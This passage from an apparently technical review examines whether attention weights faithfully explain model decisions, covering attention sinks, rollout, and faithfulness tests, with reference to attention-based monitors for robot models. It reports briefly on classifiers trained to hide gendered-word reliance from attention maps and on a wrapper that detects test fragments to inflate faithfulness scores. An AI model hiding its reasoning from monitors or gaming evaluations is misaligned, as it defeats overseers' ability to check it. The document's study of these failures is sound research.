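The gradient did not have this advantage when only one input was removed. In 14 of 24 models, removing the input with the highest attention weight changed more decisions than removing the one with the highest gradient. Attention was thus better at picking out one important input than at finding all of them. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's driving model showed the same weakness in scenes with more than one relevant object.

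Attention ranked inputs about as well as the gradient, or better, when hidden states did not mix information. Overall, Serrano and Smith described attention as a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

### Very different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace tested their second expectation by changing the weights of a trained model while keeping its hidden states fixed. To measure how much the prediction changed, they used the total variation distance:

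$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1,\hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

Here $\hat{y}_{1i}$ and $\hat{y}_{2i}$ are the probabilities of class i before and after the change. If a prediction moves from 90% positive and 10% negative to 85% and 15%, the distance is 0.05. For the difference between two sets of weights, α and β, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha,\beta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \beta_i \ln\frac{\beta_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{\alpha_i+\beta_i}{2}$$

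The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.69, when no word has a nonzero weight in both. Moving most of the weight from the first of three words to the last, from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), gives a divergence of 0.31.

In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. For one negative film review, this changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. For many texts, the difference between the two sets of weights, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, was close to its maximum of 0.69. In the film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the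 model gave the same prediction.

Different attention weights can produce the same prediction. Suppose the hidden states of three words, taken alone, would give scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the model's score is their attention-weighted average. Weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) give a score of 1, and so do weights of (0, 1, 0), even though the two sets put weight on entirely different words.

The exceptions included discharge notes in which the model found diabetes. Shuffling the attention weights for these notes often changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis. In such cases, attention has to fall on those words.

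### The reply: weights belong to the model that learned them

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding of weak correlations but rejected the conclusion drawn from alternative weights. They argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. In the three-word example, the model still computed its score from one particular set of weights, even though another set would give the same score. A binary classifier reduces a review, which averages 179 words in that dataset, to a single number, so it would be surprising if only one set of weights could produce that number.

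Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that the alternative weights did not come from any model. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters. A fair test would need a complete model that had learned to produce different weights but the same predictions for all texts. They built such a model, which they called an adversary, and added three other tests.

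The simplest test in "Attention is not not Explanation" replaces the learned weights with uniform ones and retrains the model. If performance stays the same, the task doesn't need attention, and the learned weights are weak evidence of what decided the output. On two news datasets the scores differed by less than 0.01, so the paper excludes both from further analysis.

Another test measures how much the weights vary by chance, by training the same model eight times from different random starting values. The weights were similar each time for short film-review sentences but differed widely for discharge notes without a diabetes diagnosis. Finding very different weights for those notes therefore isn't surprising.

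Wiegreffe and Pinter used a diagnostic test to check whether attention weights contain useful information outside the model that produced them. They froze the weights from a trained BiLSTM and used them in training a simple model that processes each word separately. If the weights emphasise informative words, they should help this model too.

To train the adversary, they minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

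where a is the adversary and b the original model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. The next table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and the share of positive cases found (1 is perfect). The adversary is the one trained with λ = 0.001, whose weights also served in the diagnostic test.

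| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| BiLSTM adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
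| Simple model, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple model did better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights helped much less on three of the tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights learned through normal training contain real information about which words matter.

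But the adversary's results also confirm much of the original objection. On full film reviews, it matched the normal model's score even though its attention weights differed by an average of 0.615, close to the maximum. These alternative weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had constructed by hand, but they came from a complete, working model.

The diagnostic test can't resolve this difficulty, because it measures whether the weights point to informative words, and the model may not be using those words at their own positions. The adversary still classifies reviews correctly, presumably because its hidden states carry information from elsewhere in the text. Its weights would mislead anyone who used them to find the words that decided the output.

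Wiegreffe and Pinter warned against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a model's decision. In AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they advised researchers to test each task and model separately.

### Why not use a method designed for the purpose?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the debate had skipped the more basic question of why a developer would use attention to find which inputs mattered most when saliency methods already exist for that purpose. Saliency methods follow the calculation from the input to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle, where information from different inputs may already be mixed.

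One such method multiplies each input by its gradient to measure how much that input contributed to the output. The gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to the input. In a model that computes 3x + y, the output is three times as sensitive to x as to y, but if x is 0.1 and y is 2, x contributes 0.3 and y contributes 2.

Bastings and Filippova also noted that anyone who trusts gradients enough to judge attention by its agreement with them could use gradients as the explanation instead.

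Saliency methods have problems too. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes an experiment that compared saliency maps from a properly trained image classifier with maps from networks with random weights or random training labels. Only two of the tested methods fully passed, and most of the others produced similar, sensible-looking maps even when the network had learned nothing useful. Removing inputs is also imperfect, as Bastings and Filippova acknowledge, because a text with a missing word may confuse the model just because it is unlike the training data.

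Speed matters more for robots than it did for text classifiers. Computing gradients requires a backward pass through the network, which Bastings and Filippova considered "extremely efficient". But in a robot model like Park and colleagues', a backward pass would add far more delay than recomputing the weights of a single attention head.

The survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that attention is still worth studying because the model computes it anyway, so it would be convenient if it also explained something. That convenience is a good reason to test attention as a signal, but it isn't evidence that the signal is right.

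Explanations can also fail to help the people who use them. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) divided 180 people without a background in computer vision into nine groups and had them judge when an image classifier would be right or wrong about photographs of birds. Five groups saw heat maps of the important image regions, and one saw no explanations. The heat maps did not significantly improve people's judgement. Explanations based on concepts such as stripes did, as did explanations of what would have to change in the image for the classifier to decide differently.

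Despite its title, the study tested heat maps from saliency methods such as Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, not attention weights. Its classifier was VGG-16, an older image network without an attention layer. The result therefore counts against the saliency methods that Bastings and Filippova recommend instead of attention, at least for lay users (they had developers in mind). It is also a reason to doubt that showing a robot operator a heat map, whichever method produces it, will lead to better decisions.

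### How much of this applies to transformers?

The classifiers of 2019 mostly had one attention layer, or two at most, with a single set of weights per layer. Robot models like the one Jeong and colleagues monitor have many heads in every layer, each with its own set of weights. Bibal and colleagues found that only a few contributions to the debate examined models with several heads per layer.

Attention appears to matter more in transformers. Neely and colleagues repeated the test with uniform weights on a task where the model judges how two sentences relate. A BiLSTM's accuracy fell only from 66.7% to 65.9%, while DistilBERT's fell from 77.9% to 59.9%. The objection that a model doesn't need its attention weights is therefore much weaker for transformers, although DistilBERT lost only about one percentage point on full film reviews.

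A popular explanation of the disagreement is that attention is unimportant when a model classifies a single text but essential when it relates two texts, as work described by Bibal and colleagues suggests. The architecture must matter too, because the BiLSTM handled pairs of sentences almost as well without learned weights.

Information is mixed more in a transformer, because every layer mixes the positions again. The effect of a single attention weight is also harder to isolate. In a classifier with one attention layer, researchers can change the weights and keep everything before them fixed, but changing a weight in an early layer of a transformer also changes the hidden states and weights in all later layers. The survey cites a philosophical version of this objection, that attention weights alone can never be a causal explanation. Experiments can still measure the total effect of such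 a change, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) does this for language models that generate text.

### Which objections matter to a monitor?

Alternative weights are a direct problem for an engineer who wants to know why the arm moved, but they matter much less for a monitor that predicts failures, because it reads the trained model's own, unaltered weights. If the share of attention on the target is low in runs that fail and high in runs that succeed, the signal is useful even if other weights would have led to the same movements.

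In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) provide some evidence for this distinction. They ranked hidden states by mutual information, which is how much knowing a hidden state reduces uncertainty about the output, and compared this with the ranking by attention weight. The two rankings agreed well for additive attention, the type common in the 2019 classifiers (an average τ of 0.80, weighted toward the top ranks). Training an adversary reduced the agreement by at most 0.09, so the weights could change a lot and still indicate which hidden states carried information about the output.

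The agreement was much weaker, at 0.45, for scaled dot-product attention, which transformers use. The ranking also meant little when the weights were close together. This supports the rule in KNOWS that the top object must have a clear lead before the filter exempts it.

Two models can perform equally well but distribute their attention very differently, so a monitor's threshold chosen for one may be useless for the other. A team that retrains its robot model would have to check the monitor again, even if the robot's success rate has not changed. Someone could also create such a difference on purpose. Bibal and colleagues describe classifiers trained to hide their reliance on gendered words from the attention map.

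The removal experiments by Serrano and Smith matter most for systems that ignore inputs with low attention. Decisions in their classifiers often depended on inputs ranked far down by attention, which such a system would miss. The risk is smaller for KNOWS because an object never loses its protection due to low attention.

The weak correlation between attention weights and gradients hardly matters for a monitor, because its designers can check its alarms against recorded failures, a better standard than another explanation method. But this check doesn't show that attention explains the model's output. If OGAM stops a robot and its log shows attention moving to the stove, the stop may be correct whether or not the stove affected the output.

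## Why can a heavily attended input have little influence?

An attention weight only partly determines what an input contributes. The attention head multiplies the weight by the input's value vector, which may be long or short, and later layers mix the result with information from other positions.

Suppose a head gives weight 0.9 to an input whose value vector has length 0.1, and weight 0.1 to an input whose value vector has length 5. Their contributions have lengths 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The second input gets a tenth of the attention but contributes more than five times as much as the first.

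Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this product instead of the weight alone. They write a head's output at position i as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of input j after the head's output matrix has transformed it. Their measure is the length of $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$. In one head of BERT, an early transformer language model, the length of f(x) ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so two inputs with equal weights could differ thirteenfold in what they contributed.

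BERT gives very large attention weights to a marker that separates passages of text in its input. But the marker's vectors tend to be short where its weights are high (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributes little. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on a German–English translation model by checking which German word it linked to each English word. Using the weighted vectors instead of the weights alone lowered the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0% in the best layer and from 68.5% to 60.4% averaged over all layers, so the choice of layer made far more difference than the choice of measure.

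The length of a contribution is also an imperfect measure of its influence, because it ignores direction. Two contributions of length 0.5 that point in opposite directions cancel out, but the measure still counts both in full.

### Attention sinks

A head's weights always add up to 1, so it has to give weight to some inputs even when none matches the query. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that language models put much of this spare weight on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are, and named them attention sinks. The first tokens can serve this purpose because every later position can attend to them.

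Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a book while keeping only 1,024 tokens in memory. With only the most recent tokens, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 5,158. Keeping the book's first four tokens in place of four recent ones lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks worked almost as well, at 5.60, so the content of the tokens hardly matters.

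A sink's content has little influence, but its presence keeps the other inputs' contributions small, so a model collapses when its sinks are removed. If a sink has a weight of 0.8, deleting it multiplies every other weight by five, and a head that was adding almost nothing then adds a lot.

Attention sinks occur in most kinds of transformer. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists separators in BERT, first tokens in language models and plain background patches in image models as examples. The causes vary between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 to three interacting components, each of which is missing from at least one other model that also has sinks.

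### Sinks in images and robot models

A sink on a background patch looks the same as attention to the background's content. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) examined ten vision-language models and counted a patch as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times the attention it would get under an even split. In seven of the models, sinks received between 24% and 81% of the attention within the image.

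In four of those seven, the sinks supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output, measured by vector length. Zhang and colleagues then edited the keys of the sink patches so that they no longer attracted attention. This changed the models' accuracy by at most three percentage points. Before the edit, the most-attended patch was never on the object in question. Afterwards, it was on the object in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model.

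In the other three models, all from the Gemma-4 family, the sinks have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the output of their layers. Removing the sinks changed the models' predictions. Ignoring heavily attended background patches would therefore be right for only some models.

Changing the language model can also create sinks. Sinks receive 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B but 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which uses the same image encoder with a different language model.

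Robot models have the same problem. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a household-robot competition, reports that the attention maps of the team's 2025 model were nearly useless. The same few cells received high attention in all three cameras in every episode. After the team added extra tokens to absorb spare attention, the maps followed the objects and the grippers, although the tokens were not yet absorbing that attention early in training.

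*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of π0.5, the robot model that KNOWS runs beside. In one early layer, the token that marks the start of the input gets 78% of the attention, and all image patches together get 1.2%. The start token's value vector has a length of 0.73, compared with 12.50 for a typical patch. Multiplying average attention by average length gives about 0.57 for the start token and at most 0.15 for the whole image, so by this measure the start token still contributes more in this layer, despite its shorter value vector.

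Zheng and colleagues replaced the start token's value with one from a different scene, and the robot succeeded in 107 of 250 runs, the same number as before. When they set the value to zero instead, the robot succeeded in 140. In a second test, zeroing raised the success rate by only 6 percentage points, and they don't claim that the gain holds for other models. The start token therefore affects the robot's movements but carries almost no information about the scene, so attention to it can't show which object the arm is heading for.

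### What a sink does to a signal

In the following example, half of the sink's weight moves to the objects, in the same proportions as before.

| | Sink | Bowl | Plate | Stove | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| After | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 1.24 |

The bowl's share triples, although it gets 60% of the attention on objects in both cases. Entropy rises by 80%, which an entropy monitor would take for scattering attention. If s is the sink's weight and $H_r$ is the entropy among the remaining positions, the total is

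$$H = -s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s) + (1-s)H_r$$

In the example, $H_r$ stays at 0.94, so the whole change comes from $s$. When $s$ is close to 1, $H$ is close to 0 however disordered the rest of the pattern is.

Some signals, like Attention Tracker's ratio, are less affected by attention sinks. The ratio counts only the attention on the instruction and the data, so it excludes sinks outside those two texts, though it still includes any sink within them, such as a punctuation mark.

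### Does gated attention remove sinks?

Sinks may exist because they are a head's only way to contribute nothing. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave heads another way by multiplying each head's output by a gate. The gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current position. They compared several designs in a language model with 15 billion parameters.

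| Gate | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate for each head and each entry of its output | 4.8% |
| One number per head | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| On the value vectors instead of the output | 29.7% |
| Same for every input | 36.4% |

The gate removes the sink only if it can shut off a single head at a single position. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) also reports that gates eliminate sinks when they depend on the model's current state, but not when they are fixed. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) could not reproduce the effect in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, but their models had only about a million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

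Gating solves one problem for a monitor but creates another, because an input can get a high attention weight and still have little influence. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) points out that the weights still add up to 1 after gating. A head can put 0.67 of its attention on the bowl, but if its gate is at 0.05, almost none of that information gets through. Such cases must be common, because the average gate value in Qiu and colleagues' best design was 0.116. A monitor for a gated model therefore has to record the gates as well as the weights.

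### Positions stop standing for single inputs

Even when a large weight falls on a long vector, the information in that vector may not come mainly from the input patch at that position. By a late layer, the position that started as the bowl patch also holds information from many other patches.

In BERT, most of a position's hidden state comes from other words, though its own word usually remains identifiable. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each position's own word contributed to its hidden state. The median was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another word contributed more than the position's own in 30% of cases. A simple linear map could still identify the original word 93% of the time.

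Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the original inputs. Both start by correcting for the residual connection, through which each layer adds its result to what the position already held:

$$A = 0.5\,W_{att} + 0.5\,I$$

$W_{att}$ is a layer's attention matrix, averaged over its heads. The identity matrix I represents the part that a position keeps from the previous layer. Attention rollout combines the two into a corrected matrix for each layer, then multiplies these matrices layer by layer.

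Suppose that in layer 2 the movement position gives 0.7 of its attention to the bowl's position and 0.3 to the stove's. In layer 1, each of these two positions gave some attention to the other:

| Layer 1 | From the bowl patch | From the stove patch |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl's position, attention weights | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Bowl's position, corrected | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Stove's position, attention weights | 0.2 | 0.8 |
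| Stove's position, corrected | 0.1 | 0.9 |

After correction, the weights in layer 2 are 0.35 and 0.15, and the remaining 0.5 stays at the movement position. Rollout gives the bowl patch 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.225 and the stove patch 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.275. The last layer gives more weight to the bowl, but more of the information comes from the stove.

Attention flow treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the most that could flow from each input to the final position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, at most 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 can flow from the stove and 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45 from the bowl.

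Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time, measured how much the prediction changed, and correlated that change with each attention measure.

| Layer | Attention weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

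Raw attention weights work best in the first layer, before any mixing of information between tokens, and fail in the middle layers. On DistilBERT, though, no method's correlation with gradients exceeded 0.14.

Attention rollout and attention flow track only attention, leaving out the value vectors and the other operations inside each layer. Rollout also gives the same map whichever output one wants to explain, so it can't distinguish the patches that moved the arm left from those that closed the gripper. In models where tokens attend only to earlier tokens, both methods are biased towards the start of the input, where attention sinks often are. The computation needed for flow also grows with the fourth power of the number of positions, so doubling the positions multiplies it by 16.

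### When different weights give exactly the same output

Jain and Wallace found very different weights that left a prediction almost unchanged. Brunner and colleagues proved that in a transformer the output can stay exactly the same. Let a be one row of attention weights, and let T be the matrix whose rows are the vectors f(x) of all positions. The head's output is aT. If some change $\tilde{a}$ satisfies $\tilde{a}T = 0$, then

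$$(a + \tilde{a})\,T = aT$$

Such changes must exist when there are more positions than entries in a value vector, because some rows of T are then combinations of others. Requiring the new weights to add up to 1 removes one more degree of freedom. The weights also can't be negative, but softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough change is always possible. With 196 image patches and value vectors of 64 entries, the weights can change in at least 196 − 64 − 1 = 131 independent directions without affecting the output.

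The proof uses the value vectors but leaves out the queries and keys that produce the weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that key vectors with few dimensions limit which weights a head can produce. Some of the alternative weights that the proof allows may therefore be impossible in a given model.

Part of any change in the attention weights may have no effect on the head's output, but a monitor could still raise an alarm over it. Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which removes this part of the weights. In BERT, effective attention matched the ordinary weights for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverged from them as texts grew longer. Some of its values are negative, so one can't treat them as shares or compute an entropy from them.

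### Which corrections can a monitor use?

Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors takes little extra computation, since the model has already computed those vectors. It reduces the effect of attention sinks with short vectors, but it ignores the vectors' direction, and each vector still mixes information from different inputs.

OGAM's gradient weighting takes direction into account. If g is the gradient of the movement with respect to the head's output, then the gradient with respect to the weight on input j is

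$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_j} = g \cdot v_j$$

The gradient of the movement with respect to an input's attention weight is small if the input's value vector $v_j$ is short or points in a direction that doesn't affect the movement. However, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and removing an object from the scene is a large change. The gradient also doesn't undo the mixing of information between positions, so a high score for the bowl's position may reflect information about the stove.

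Excluding sinks requires finding them first. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) suggests looking for high weights on short value vectors, but this would miss the sinks in Gemma-4. Zhang and colleagues found that key direction is a more reliable sign, because the keys of sink patches point in nearly the same direction as the key of the sink in the text. Comparing these directions separated sink patches from other patches with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all seven models that had sink patches, though none was a robot model.

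Rescaling the remaining weights after removing the sink can make trivial differences look decisive. If the sink has a weight of 0.98, the bowl 0.012 and the stove 0.008, rescaling gives the bowl 60% and the stove 40%. An almost idle head then produces the same reading as one that puts 60% of its full weight on the bowl, unless the monitor also tracks the sink's weight.

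## How is faithfulness tested, and what do the tests find?

Raw attention, gradient-weighted attention and attention rollout can rank the same inputs differently. To test whether a ranking is faithful, researchers remove some inputs or alter the attention weights, then measure how the output changes. Most of these tests come from language processing, where removing a word is easy.

### Deleting inputs and keeping them

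*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defines the two most common tests. Both take the highest-scoring words of a text x as the explanation r. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the explanation is deleted from the text, and sufficiency is the drop when only the explanation remains. A more faithful explanation has higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency.

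Suppose a model gives a film review a 90% probability of being positive. Deleting the two words with the most attention lowers this to 60%, a comprehensiveness of 0.30. Keeping only those two words gives 85%, a sufficiency of 0.05. These scores are less convincing if deleting two random words lowers the probability to 65%, because choosing the words by attention then accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.30 drop.

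*ERASER* repeats the deletion with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and averages the results. The next table gives comprehensiveness for a classifier with a single attention layer on top of BERT. LIME estimates importance from the model's outputs on many altered copies of the text.

| Task | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
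| Checking claims against sources | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Ranking words by attention clearly beats ranking them at random on film reviews, but only barely on the next three tasks. On the last task, attention fails the sufficiency test because keeping only its top words lowered the predicted probability more than keeping random ones did (0.583 against 0.487). LIME's lead comes partly from the test's design, because LIME finds important words by removing words, and the test scores them the same way.

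On film reviews, attention was less faithful than LIME but better matched the words that people had marked as important, so someone judging the explanations by eye would have preferred attention.

### Text the model has never seen

As Bastings and Filippova acknowledged, removing words from a text can change a model's output simply because the resulting text is unfamiliar. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a model that classifies single words. To test a word's importance, one replaces it with a mask marker. If the marker never occurred in training, the model's output for it depends largely on random starting values and training settings, so every importance score is measured against an arbitrary number.

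Their remedy is to add a copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and made the models much more robust to fragments. But it also produces a different model, and a robot developer could learn little about the original by testing the new one. The developer would therefore have to deploy the model trained this way.

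In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show that faithfulness scores can be greatly inflated without changing the explanations. They wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that detects whether a text is complete or a fragment from a faithfulness test. The program sends complete texts to the normal model and gives fragments whatever output maximises the score. Attention's comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's F1 score on complete reviews stayed at 92.4. Even randomly chosen words reached 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the program.

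An honest developer wouldn't build such a program, but the experiment shows that the score depends on how the model treats fragments, which ordinary use never reveals.

Robotics researchers can partly avoid this problem by removing whole objects from a simulation. When Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed vehicles from simulated traffic, the scene was still an ordinary road. Blanking a patch of a camera image is more like deleting a word from a sentence, because it leaves an unnatural input.

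### Soft perturbation and the amount of text that survives

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes a gentler test, which randomly sets some entries of each word's vector to zero. Words with higher scores keep more of their entries in the sufficiency version and lose more in the comprehensiveness version. The test uses every word's score, whereas deletion depends only on which words are in the top group.

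In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (January 2026) showed that faithfulness scores also depend on how much text is kept. The version of the test they examined keeps each word's vector with a probability equal to the word's attribution score. With attribution scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, it keeps an average of 1.16 words. The square roots of these scores, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, rank the words identically but keep an average of 1.80 words. Keeping more text tends to keep the output closer to the original, which raises the sufficiency score.

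The effect was large enough that random scores beat attention. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and reached a sufficiency of 0.132, while attention kept 17 words and reached 0.052 (higher is better in this test). Huang and Chan's own method scored slightly higher than random, but it kept 62 words.

They correct for this by raising all scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

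$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

In the example, α = 1/2 raises the average from 0.29 to 0.45. When methods are compared at the same π, the same amount of text is kept on average. Huang and Chan compare methods at targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise each by the area under the resulting curve.

With the correction, attention from the last layer beat random scores on sufficiency in both language models tested, by 0.493 to 0.427 in one and 0.461 to 0.365 in the other. On comprehensiveness it was about level with random scores, at 0.768 against 0.779 and 0.507 against 0.499. These are averages, and results varied widely between tasks. On short film-review sentences, attention scored 0.336 in one model, compared with 0.466 for random scores.

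Most methods beat a random baseline only when more than half of the text was kept. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. The second possibility would matter more for KNOWS, which depends on identifying the single top object correctly.

Changing the text can also shift the attention weights, so part of the measured effect may come from the model using the remaining words differently. Huang and Chan therefore offer a variant that keeps the attention weights at their original values and changes only the content.

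### Does the input push the output up or down?

A word can receive a high attention weight even when it counts against the model's decision. For example, if a model classifies a review as negative, "horrible garbage" supports that decision and "good service" opposes it, but both have positive attention weights.

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) tests faithfulness by removing the input with the largest weight and checking whether the model's confidence moves in the direction the explanation implies. If attention marks a word as supporting the prediction but confidence rises without it, the test counts a violation. The test averages over three ways of removing an input to reduce the influence of any one method: cutting it out, setting its attention to zero and replacing it with a mask. The table gives the percentage of violations.

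| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Attention × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Gradient-weighted attention does far better, which supports OGAM's approach, as long as the calculation keeps the gradient's sign. But violations became more common as models got deeper, so a robot model with dozens of layers could do worse than these figures.

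Sufficiency tests do not detect when attention has the wrong sign. In two models that answer questions about images, raw attention had the wrong sign in about 40% of cases, yet it scored at least as well on sufficiency as gradient-weighted attention.

A robot's model may attend to a glass because the arm has to go around it or because the glass is the target. The attention weight alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, and the difference could decide whether a filter protects the glass.

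### Beating random words

A comparison with random selection would expose many of these problems, but researchers often leave it out. Hase and colleagues gave several explanation methods the same computing budget as a random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the best. Only one method, a search they had designed themselves, consistently beat the random search.

In March 2026, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built a test around this comparison. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, alter the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

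$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{kept}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{original}) - s(\text{empty})}$$

Here s is the model's score for its original prediction. In the paper's example, s for the prediction "positive" is 0.78 on "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and 0.50 on an empty text. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so these two words retain (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal. The paper repeats the calculation with 50 random sets of words of the same size. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. A method no better than chance would have a win rate of about 50%.

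The next table gives attention's win rates when the other tokens are deleted, with 500 texts per task.

| Model | Sentence pairs | News topics | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 86.4 | 56.0 | 53.2 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.2 | 47.5 | 53.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.3 | 62.2 | 68.4 | 94.9 |
| Mistral | 71.1 | 51.7 | 57.5 | 83.8 |
| LFM2 | 66.6 | 57.0 | 45.4 | 50.3 |
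| GPT-2 | 64.0 | 70.8 | 60.6 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek | 63.7 | 49.4 | 62.2 | 84.6 |

Attention falls below 50% in 4 of these 28 combinations, and the gradient does in 14. The gradient often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. This weakens the case for using plain gradients as the standard for judging attention.

Basu and Chakraborty also ran the test by replacing words with words from other texts instead of deleting them. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, this lowered attention's win rate from 86.4%, which is strongly faithful, to 42.6%, which is worse than random. On long film reviews, it raised Llama's win rate from 71.3% to 91.8%. Qwen's result on sentence pairs hardly changed (77.3% and 77.5%), so it is much stronger evidence than Llama's.

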